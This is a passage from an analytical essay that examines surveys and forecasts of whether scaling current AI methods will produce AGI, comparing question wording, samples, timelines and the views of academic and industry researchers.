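In the same survey, 23 of the 103 respondents (22.3%) said that AGI already exists, three more than said current methods were sufficient. If AGI already exists, existing methods produced it, so all 23 should apparently have called current methods sufficient, but at least three did not. Random error can't explain this, because the same people answered both questions.

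Three is also the lowest possible number. It is right only if all 20 respondents who called current methods sufficient believed AGI had arrived. But another 24.3% of respondents expected AGI within two years, and some of them presumably considered current methods sufficient too. If only half of the 20 believed AGI had arrived, 13 of the 23 who said it had would have given answers that seem to contradict each other.

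There are more charitable explanations than carelessness. Some respondents may have meant that AGI did need a fundamental breakthrough and that it had already happened, perhaps with reasoning models. Others may have thought AGI was already here, so a question about how to reach it made no sense to them and they picked whichever answer looked least wrong. Alliancy interprets the claim that AGI exists as a sign of continuing disagreement over its definition. But Cybernews supplied a definition, so either people disagreed about whether today's systems satisfy it or they used their own.

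Other surveys contain similar oddities, including the mismatch between AAAI's results on neural networks and on scaling. When Højer and colleagues asked which features of intelligence were missing from systems such as ChatGPT, 47% of respondents did not tick "embodiment", defined as being situated in a physical environment, even though ChatGPT has no body. Some of them probably skipped the box because they thought a body was irrelevant to intelligence. If so, they were answering a slightly different question from the one asked.

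People tend to answer such items in a few seconds, interpret them in their own way, and don't have to reconcile one answer with the next. Differences of a few points between items are therefore not worth interpreting, but larger ones can be. Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts across many fields, and the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose 17 points to 69.6%. Attentive respondents should give this pattern of answers, since superintelligence is a harder target. The size of the rise also shows how much a sufficiency result depends on the level of capability the survey asks about.

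### Comparing the questions

The table puts these results beside AAAI's.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Sample and recruitment | Result | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI | Up to 475 people from the AAAI community, who chose their topics | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | (a), perhaps (b) |
| Michael and colleagues, May–June 2022 | Whether scaled-up existing techniques could solve any important NLP problem | 327 published NLP authors, through mailing lists, Twitter and personal contact | 17% agreed | (a), for language only |
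| Same survey | Whether large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | Same | 57% agreed | None |
| Same survey | Whether some NLP problems will require expert-designed biases | Same | 51% agreed | (d), roughly, for language only |
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | Whether future systems "based on similar technology" will be intelligent | 291 researchers from several fields, through mailing lists and social media | 60% disagreed | (b), perhaps (c), for intelligence |
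| Cybernews, October 2026 | Whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 103 published researchers, online; recruitment method not reported | 52% breakthrough needed, 26% current methods might suffice, 19% they suffice | (a) or (b) against (c) or (d) |

The differences in the last column can produce very different percentages from the same opinions. Of the 100 hypothetical researchers divided among claims (a) to (d), 90 would doubt that scaled-up existing techniques could produce AGI, but only 50 would say that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. A reader who saw the first result and, a few years later, the second might wrongly conclude that researchers had become more confident in current methods.

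Only one question in the table comes close to testing (d) alone, and it concerns language problems in 2022. None separates (c) from (d) for AGI. For example, a Cybernews respondent who expects a better kind of memory for neural networks and one who thinks neural networks are a dead end would both have called for a breakthrough, even though they would disagree about nearly everything a laboratory should do next.

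#### The trouble with "might be sufficient"

Even two surveys about the same claim can be hard to compare if they offer different answers. AAAI's scale included "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which are rough statements of probability. Cybernews offered a choice between sufficient, possibly sufficient and insufficient without a breakthrough. The middle option doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Someone who gives current methods a 30% chance of being enough could truthfully choose it, and so could someone who gives them 70%, but only the first would count as a doubter on AAAI's scale.

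The Cybernews result can't be converted exactly into AAAI's terms, because the published figures don't show which way the 27 people who chose the middle answer leaned. If all of them thought success more likely than not, the doubters would be only the 52.4% who said a breakthrough was needed, but if all of them thought it unlikely, the doubters would be 78.6%. AAAI's 76% falls inside that range.

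A middle option also attracts people who have no view or would rather not commit. In an international survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of researchers said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed, and the remaining quarter were neutral. (That question doesn't test any of the four claims, because it doesn't specify which methods the research will use.) About a quarter of respondents took the middle position in both surveys. If AAAI had offered only "likely" and "unlikely" as answers, respondents who had no view or didn't want to commit would have had to pick a side, and a slight preference would have counted as much as a firm conviction.

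Leaving out a neutral midpoint also has drawbacks. Michael and colleagues did so deliberately, to make respondents consider where they stood, and told them to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they leaned even slightly. They also let people say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little, and excluded those answers from the percentages. Højer and colleagues offered neither a midpoint nor an "unsure" option on their question about future systems, and some respondents complained that the questionnaire forced them to oversimplify. Strong disagreement fell from 31% on the question about current systems to 16% on the one about future systems. The team notes that some of that fall may reflect reluctance to make firm predictions rather than greater optimism about the technology.

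Some carefully thought-out opinions would not fit any of these scales. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who spoke at the 2024 workshop that Feng and colleagues summarise, expected AI built by scaling to be impressive but to have blind spots because it depends too heavily on data. She also thought several kinds of digital intelligence might develop by separate routes, each with different strengths. She could reasonably have answered Cybernews with either "might be sufficient" or "breakthrough needed", depending on how serious she thought the blind spots would be. A survey team could avoid much of this ambiguity by defining AGI and asking separately for the probability that each of the four claims is true. Readers could then count everyone below a chosen cutoff, such as 50% or 10%, as a doubter and apply the same cutoff to every survey that asked in this way.

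## What do forecasts of AGI dates say about scaling?

The sufficiency surveys had between 103 and 475 respondents, and none used a random sample. Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive are often much larger and better designed, but a date alone doesn't show whether a respondent thinks scaling will be enough. Respondents could give a late date because they expect computing power to grow slowly, or an early one because they expect new ideas soon.

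### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked researchers to forecast AGI dates since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team listed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). In a pilot, the team offered payment to about 1,000 people and invited another 1,000 without it. Payment raised the response rate, so the team offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

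Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also checked, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whether the people who replied were unusual. They report that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. The invitation gave few clues about the content, and 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. AAAI's respondents, by contrast, could see the topics and choose to answer on AGI.

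The main question was about HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better than human workers. Half of the respondents who received it gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

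Such an average can hide disagreement about scaling. Suppose half of the respondents trust scaling and give HLMI a 90% chance by 2040, while the other half doubt it and give 10%. The average is then 50%, although no respondent gave that probability.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date by which HLMI was given a 50% chance of arriving moved earlier again, to 2042.

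| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last column comes from a separate question about occupations instead of tasks, and differences in wording probably explain part of the gap of more than 50 years. The most recent answers were over 18 months old when they were published. The team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples.

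These dates are forecasts of progress by any method, not just current approaches. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers allow for new methods that scientists might invent along the way. A supporter of any of claims (a) to (d) could answer 2047. The paper's main results for 2023 don't cover which methods would lead to HLMI or how far progress depends on compute.

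Many respondents may have arrived at their dates by extrapolating the progress they had seen. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. The past progress came from both larger models and new ideas, so respondents could extrapolate it without having an opinion about which mattered more.

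### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asks the same group new questions roughly every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The group includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters, who have accurate records in forecasting tournaments but usually don't specialise in AI.

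FRI asked the panel about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the standard for AGI as outperforming professionals in the top 10% of their field. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds that the AI must do so throughout mainly non-physical work, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

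The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is a conditional date, which leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The unconditional chance by 2050 is

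0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't necessarily belong to the same person. Still, 2057 is a fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 2042 than 2050 is, and the definitions differ too. LEAP's leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes.

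The panel is also predicting its own future opinion, which could lag behind the technology. FRI has previously confused a forecast of opinion with the probability of an outcome. It asked experts what share of panelists would say that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 best matched reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. But an expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that a majority will. FRI corrected the report after a reader objected.

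*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median is therefore the middle of a wide range of forecasts. FRI also analysed 1.7 million words in which panelists explained their forecasts. Such explanations show more about people's views on scaling than dates do, but FRI's overview is qualitative and doesn't count how many panelists doubt that scaling will be enough.

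The panel expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, some twenty years before its median date for AGI. The 2030 forecast is for a benchmark from the research organisation METR that measures the length of the tasks AI can do. The gap could mean that experts expect scaling to stall, or it could equally reflect a definition of AGI that requires excellence across many occupations.

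### When dates move

AI Impacts surveys a new group each time, so its forecast dates could shift because different people answered. The team checked for this in 2023, when it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and found that researchers from the original two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

Surveying the same people again is a stricter test of whether forecasts have changed. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 296 researchers, most of them in late 2019, and also contacted everyone who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The new respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the team calculated from the 2016 answers. Among the 49 people whose answers the team could match across both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not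 statistically significant. A stable date for the field is still compatible with individuals changing their minds.

LEAP should eventually provide much better evidence of this kind. Its record of revisions is still short, because the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave, in summer 2025.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an older FRI project, a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants estimated when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and the median among the 12 to 15 experts who answered was 45.5%. The 2026 LEAP answers imply about 40% by 2050 for experts and slightly more for superforecasters. Superforecasters seem to have become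 much more confident that AGI will exist by 2050, while experts' estimates hardly changed, but the comparison is rough because the two projects used different people, definitions and judges.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have moved their AGI dates earlier in recent years. This alone does not show that they became more confident in scaling. A forecaster who chose an earlier date after using a reasoning model may have taken the model as proof that more compute works, or that new ideas arrive faster than she had thought.

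### What a late date implies

The date a model forecasts can depend heavily on its assumptions about what drives progress in AI. Grace and colleagues cite a review that included a "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much compute AI will need by comparing it with living brains and gave a median date of 2052. Another model in the review, which treated progress as the accumulation of insights, gave a median date after the year 3000.

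Experts can have different reasons for forecasting a late date for AGI. If they made forecasts the way these models do, a late date would be a good sign that they thought ideas were the bottleneck. To infer doubt about scaling from a late date, a reader also needs to know when the expert thinks growth in compute will end.

Take a researcher who is sure that this growth will end by 2035, perhaps because chips and electricity become too expensive, and who gives AGI a 25% chance by then. If scaling alone is enough, AGI has to come from the compute available by 2035, so it must arrive by about that year. She therefore can't think that scaling alone is more likely to succeed than AGI is to arrive by 2035:

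P(scaling alone suffices) ≤ P(AGI by 2035) = 25%

Her probability that scaling alone will produce AGI is probably below 25%, because the 25% includes the chance that a new method succeeds where scaling alone would have failed. In AAAI's survey, she would be among those who doubt that scaling is enough.

This limit depends heavily on how sure she is that compute growth will end by 2035. If she is only 70% sure, scaling could still produce AGI later in the other 30% of cases, so her limit rises to 25% + 30% = 55%. She might now be a believer, even though her forecast for AGI by 2035 hasn't changed.

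The same reasoning applies to the LEAP results. The table shows the highest probability that an expert with the panel's median forecasts could give to scaling alone producing AGI, depending on when she is certain growth in compute will end. It treats the panel's agreement as the arrival of AGI.

| Growth in compute ends by | Highest possible probability that scaling alone suffices |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
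| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% |

An expert in the top row would have to tell AAAI that success was unlikely, while one in the bottom row could call it likely, even though their forecasts for AGI are exactly the same.

Growth in compute could also slow without stopping. Suppose compute doubles every year until 2035 and every ten years after that, and AGI needs five more doublings after 2035. AGI would then arrive in 2085. Someone who expected this would give a late date in a survey despite being certain that scaling is enough.

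The limits above apply to scaling with the compute people will actually have. A researcher might believe that today's methods would produce AGI with a million times more compute than anyone will ever afford, so her belief in scaling with unlimited compute could be much stronger. The phrases AAAI quotes from its question don't make clear whether it meant the compute people will have or the compute they could have in principle.

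*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Its reasons for a later date include a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 and the possibility that AI might need to learn continuously or remember in ways that improvised notes can't replace. The bottleneck is compatible with scaling being enough if the compute were available, whereas the memory problem suggests that something else is missing. Either would delay AGI, so a survey that recorded only the dates would not distinguish between them. The 2028 date for the bottleneck is also one writer's opinion, and experts could reasonably disagree about it by decades.

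### What an early date implies

Early dates can be misread in a similar way, because AI systems could speed up the search for whatever idea is missing. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), staff at leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, the best of which can do work that takes human experts hours to days. In some situations, AI also predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, but the paper argues that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years. Anyone who accepts that argument could hold (c), that AGI needs a major new idea, and still give a date before 2035.

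The Cybernews survey of October 2026 suggests that such people exist. Of its 103 respondents, 66.0% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said that it would need a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares correspond to 68 and 54 people. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap must be at least

68 + 54 − 103 = 19

or 18.4% of respondents. That is the minimum. If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 36 of them, or 35%, would have given both.

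The answers of the 23 respondents who said that AGI already exists are hard to interpret, which complicates this result. These respondents could account for the entire overlap of 19, but only if at least 19 of them said that AGI both exists and needs a breakthrough. If no more than 12 of them did, at least 7 other respondents expected AGI within the next five years and thought a breakthrough was still necessary.

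Very early dates are more informative. The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A researcher who expects AGI next year leaves little time for anyone to make a comparable discovery and turn it into a working system, so she probably thinks current methods are nearly enough. Few dates in the AI Impacts and LEAP results are that early.

Forecasts of more distant dates are likely to be only modest evidence of what a researcher thinks about scaling. If half of 100 researchers think today's methods plus incremental improvements will be enough, and 25 of these 50 believers expect AGI by 2035, compared with 15 of the 50 doubters, then believers make up 63% of those who expect AGI by 2035 and 42% of the rest. Even with this fairly strong link between the two opinions, learning a researcher's date moves the chance that she is a believer only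 about ten points up or down from 50%.

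## Do academic and industry researchers disagree?

An expert's employer might be a better clue to her opinion of scaling than the date she gives for AGI, and journalists often assume that it is. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts company leaders who think AGI is close with university researchers who doubt it. The contrast may be real, but the evidence is mostly remarks by a few famous people. The AAAI survey and the 2022 NLP survey both recorded where respondents worked, but neither survey's report breaks down its scaling result by employer. Nobody appears to have asked a sample of staff at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, whether scaling current approaches would be enough to produce general AI.

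### What surveys have compared

In a survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, 73% of respondents worked in academia and 22% in industry. Among the academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of industry researchers. This was the strongest link the survey measured between a personal characteristic and an opinion.

Their paper gives no such split for the scaling statement, which 17% of all respondents accepted, but readers can work out a limit. It lists the ten strongest correlations between a personal characteristic and an answer. The weakest of the ten is 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between working in industry and accepting the scaling statement isn't on the list, so it can't be stronger than about 0.19. For two yes-or-no characteristics, the correlation r depends on d, the gap between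 the two groups:

r = d × √(s(1 − s)) / √(q(1 − q))

Here, s is the share of respondents in industry (0.22) and q is the share who accepted the statement (0.17). This makes √(s(1 − s)) 0.414 and √(q(1 − q)) 0.376, so a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of about 17 percentage points. If the correlation were at that limit, roughly 30% of industry researchers and 13% of everyone else would have accepted the scaling statement.

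This is an approximation, because the team calculated its correlations from five levels of agreement instead of two, but it seems to be a fair one. For the question about private firms, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.23, close to the published 0.25. So about 70% or more of the industry researchers probably rejected the idea that scaling up existing techniques would be enough, even for language. But there were only about 72 of them, and they answered before ChatGPT existed, so their answers are a poor guide to what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think now.

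In a much larger survey by University College London (UCL), 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the respondents, and 23% worked in industry or the public sector. The paper compares sectors on several questions but does not report the AGI answers by sector.

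Three other publications draw on the same survey responses: the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a later article by team member Karanam.

The UCL results offer indirect evidence that academics and researchers in firms held similar views on AGI. Among respondents who didn't think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who did. If researchers in firms were much more convinced that AGI was coming, they should have worried less about hype than academics did, but they worried more. This evidence is weak because people can resent hype for other reasons, such as having to deal with customers who expect too much.

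The table collects the splits by employer.

| Survey | Opinion | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Private firms have too much influence | 82% | 58% |
| Same | The field should make more use of neighbouring sciences, such as linguistics | 85% | 68% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% |
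| Same | Hype is the greatest worry | 4% | 7% |
| Same | Lost jobs are the greatest worry | 7% | 9% |
| Same | Environmental damage is the greatest worry | 2% | 0% |

Academic and industry researchers differ most on how much power companies should have and what the field should study. Their views on long-term risk seem similar. Karanam found that the share most worried about existential risk was consistent across the two groups, at 3%.

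There is less evidence on whether academic and industry researchers expect human-level AI at different times. Zhang and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted their 2019 respondents' timelines. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. When the team added the question's format to the analysis, format was the only significant predictor. Timelines were 57% shorter when respondents named a year for each probability than when they named a probability for each year. The team mentions no effect of employer. Academic and industry researchers may still differ, but comparing surveys that used different formats could easily hide a difference or create a false one.

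### Who is missing

Academics dominate all of these samples, partly because they dominate the conferences that survey teams collect names from. In AI Impacts' first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry. Those shares total 103%, so some people must have counted as both.

Academics also seem more willing to reply to surveys. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. In an online discussion of an AI Impacts survey, a commenter put the difference at about 1.5 times.

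A few studies have deliberately included people from companies. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked about AI systems taking over AI research, which is relevant to how fast progress might be but not directly to whether current methods are enough. The sample is also too small to measure a split. If half of the 25 worked at laboratories, the margin of error on any percentage for that group would be close to 30 points, even with random selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) divides 111 experts into academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers, but its subject is their beliefs about safety.

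### Why AAAI's total can't settle it

Corporate researchers made up only 19% of AAAI's respondents, so the overall finding that 76% doubted scaling doesn't show what they thought. The share of other respondents who doubted it could be anywhere from 70%, if all the corporate researchers did (57 ÷ 81), to 94%, if none did (76 ÷ 81). This range assumes that the people who answered the AGI questions had the same mix of employers as the whole sample, which may not hold because AAAI let respondents choose their topics.

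Less extreme cases are more useful. Academics were 67% of respondents, and 14% belonged to neither group. Suppose 80% of academics and 76% of that remaining 14% doubted scaling. The corporate figure, c, then has to satisfy

0.67 × 80 + 0.14 × 76 + 0.19 × c = 76

which gives c = 62%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of doubt among academics.

| Academics who doubt scaling | Corporate researchers who doubt scaling |
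|---|---|
| 70% | 97% |
| 76% | 76% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 90% | 27% |

Each additional percentage point of doubt among academics lowers the corporate figure by about 3.5 points. Everything AAAI has published is consistent with both the last two rows, where most company researchers trust scaling, and the second row, where they are just as sceptical as academics.

The overall result is much less sensitive. If AAAI's corporate researchers were under-represented by the factor of 1.5 mentioned above, correcting for this would raise their share of the sample from 19% to 26%. The total would then fall from 76% to 75% in the 62% case and to 72% in the 27% case. A shortage of corporate researchers in the sample therefore isn't a good reason to think that most of AAAI's community trusts scaling.

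Even if AAAI published the split, it would be imprecise, because there were only about 90 corporate respondents. If 31% of them answered the AGI questions, the same share that answered the questions on embodied AI, the corporate figure would come from 28 people and have a margin of error of about 18 points. "Corporate research" also covers far more than frontier laboratories. A bank's fraud-detection team might count, though its members may know no more than a professor about how the largest models are developing.

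### What the leaders have said

Public statements show much sharper disagreement than the surveys do. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view", according to Barfield. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Also in February 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI.

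The dispute continued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Altman wasn't there, but he had said the world was already starting to move past AGI towards superintelligence.

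Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed with both. He said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. He thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary, and listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. This is close to claim (c), that deep learning will suffice but needs at least one major new idea. He would probably have answered AAAI's questionnaire the same way as the 76%.

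LeCun went further, saying that LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence. Two months earlier, he had left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which hopes to build world models. These would learn from video to predict what is likely to happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. LeCun called for a completely different approach, which sounds like (d), but (c) would also fit his view if his world models are neural networks trained on a new kind of task.

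Amodei and Altman are harder to place because these statements are about how soon AGI will come. Their dates are so early that both men probably hold (b), that current methods plus incremental improvements will be enough. Either could have made his statement without believing (a), that more compute and data alone will be enough.

#### Different definitions again

Some of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Hassabis requires AGI to have every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He considers coming up with an important new conjecture much harder than proving an existing one, which AI had begun to do.

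Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a lower standard in mind. In 2026 he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form that would be much better at some things than others but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been achieved. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%.

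Hassabis and Brockman could agree about everything the next model will be able to do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they differ on which human abilities AGI requires. A survey that doesn't define AGI would record them as holding opposite views.

#### Not a split between universities and companies

Two of the best-known doubters, Hassabis and LeCun, either still work for technology giants or did when they first made their doubts public. Barfield names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as exceptions to academic scepticism because they warn about the dangers of powerful AI. Their warnings show that they take powerful AI seriously, but not that they expect scaling to produce AGI.

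Other researchers don't belong clearly to either academia or industry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is an emeritus professor at New York University, but he also founded an AI company and sold it to Uber. He has criticised reliance on scaling for years and wants hybrid systems with specialised parts. Counting him as an academic would make the divide between academia and industry look clearer than it is.

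Journalists quote these people because they are famous and have strong opinions. The views of a few executives and founders don't show what their thousands of employees think, and Marcus can't speak for every professor. In the NLP survey, researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, and the public might make the same mistake about the staff of AI companies.

### Why company researchers might be more confident

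If researchers at frontier laboratories trust current approaches more than academics do, how much that should affect anyone else's opinion depends on the reason for the difference.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks the companies' claims serve a commercial purpose. The companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he told Barfield. This plausibly explains why an executive who needs to raise billions of dollars would say AGI is close. It is a less convincing explanation of what employees say in an anonymous questionnaire, although those who own shares in their employer may find it easier to believe good news about its products.

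Commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position, either. Google has as much reason as its rivals to encourage investors, yet Hassabis said that AGI needs breakthroughs. Doubters can have money at stake too. If LLMs prove to be enough, LeCun's company will find it much harder to sell an alternative.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people choose employers who share their views, so someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company investing heavily in them. This alone could produce a large gap in opinion. If 300 of 1,000 new researchers trust scaling, and 40% of them but only 10% of the other 700 join frontier laboratories, the laboratories will have 120 believers and 70 doubters. Then 63% of the laboratories' new staff trust scaling, compared with 22% of the researchers who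 went elsewhere. The gap in this example comes entirely from who chose to join, so the 63% is not evidence that scaling works.

Researchers who disagree with their company can also leave, which makes opinion inside the company a little more uniform. LeCun said that his views had made him unpopular at Meta and that the company's decision to concentrate on LLMs had contributed to his departure.

A third possibility is that laboratory staff know more. They see models before the public does and can run experiments that no university could pay for. When R&D World covered Brockman's remarks, OpenAI had reportedly just finished the main training run for an unreleased model, which he described as the result of about two years of research. If this knowledge explains the gap, outsiders should take the laboratories' confidence seriously. But this advantage should shrink once a company releases the model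 and anyone can test it. Access also can't explain why Hassabis, who presumably sees all of Google DeepMind's unreleased work, is so much more cautious than Altman and Amodei.

Academics have biases too. Few can afford to train a very large model, which gives them a professional reason to hope that other things will matter more than scale. One respondent to the UCL survey complained that only rich organisations could afford the necessary chips, and another that the most advanced research no longer happened in universities. A professor who has spent twenty years on symbolic reasoning also has a reputation to protect. In the NLP survey, people who thought private firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale (a correlation of 0.43, the strongest between questions from different parts of the survey). Michael and colleagues suggest that some researchers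 may object to industry's influence because companies lead compute-intensive research. Irritation with companies could just as well make researchers less willing to credit scaling for progress.

On the other hand, academics may be better placed to notice what large models can't do, since their careers don't depend on selling those models. They also work on a wider range of methods. Many of them may have chosen university jobs because they already doubted scaling, in which case Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation applies to them too.

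A survey could separate these explanations by following the same researchers as they change jobs. If self-selection is responsible, people who join a frontier laboratory should trust scaling more than their colleagues do before they move. If inside knowledge or financial interest is responsible, their confidence should rise after they arrive. A drop in confidence after they leave and sell their shares would suggest financial interest, because they would still know what the laboratory's experiments showed.

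## Did views change after reasoning models?

No survey team appears to have asked comparable groups of researchers, before and after the first reasoning models came out, whether current approaches would be enough for AGI. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. If these models persuaded many researchers that current approaches would be enough, the later survey should show less doubt. Following the same researchers over time would also show whether they changed their minds. The available evidence comes mostly from forecasts of when AGI will arrive and from the public statements of a few well-known people.

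### Who could have taken reasoning models into account

The table sets the main surveys against the release dates.

| Survey | When people answered | Reasoning models they could have known about |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | None |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | None |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and March 2025 | Possibly o1, o3 and R1 |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | o1, and for later respondents o3 and perhaps R1 |
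| AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | o1, and perhaps the announcement of o3 |
| LEAP, eighth wave | April–May 2026 | More than a year and a half of releases |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Two years of releases |

The reasoning chapter of AAAI's report mentions "large reasoning models" and cites DeepSeek's paper on R1, so somebody on the panel was still revising the text in January 2025 or later. But people may have answered the survey months earlier.

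Among the surveys on whether scaling is sufficient, only Cybernews's clearly came after reasoning models were in ordinary use. Playtech dates it to 1–9 October 2026, so its respondents answered before some striking results in mathematics. In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

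The AI Impacts surveys repeat a question from year to year, though it is about timing. But Portfolio notes that the largest jump towards earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, before any of these reasoning models existed.

### From 76% to 52%

In March 2025, AAAI reported that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would be enough to produce AGI. In October 2026, 52.4% of Cybernews's respondents said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Because these were separate surveys with different questions, the 24-point difference does not establish that doubt fell as reasoning models improved.

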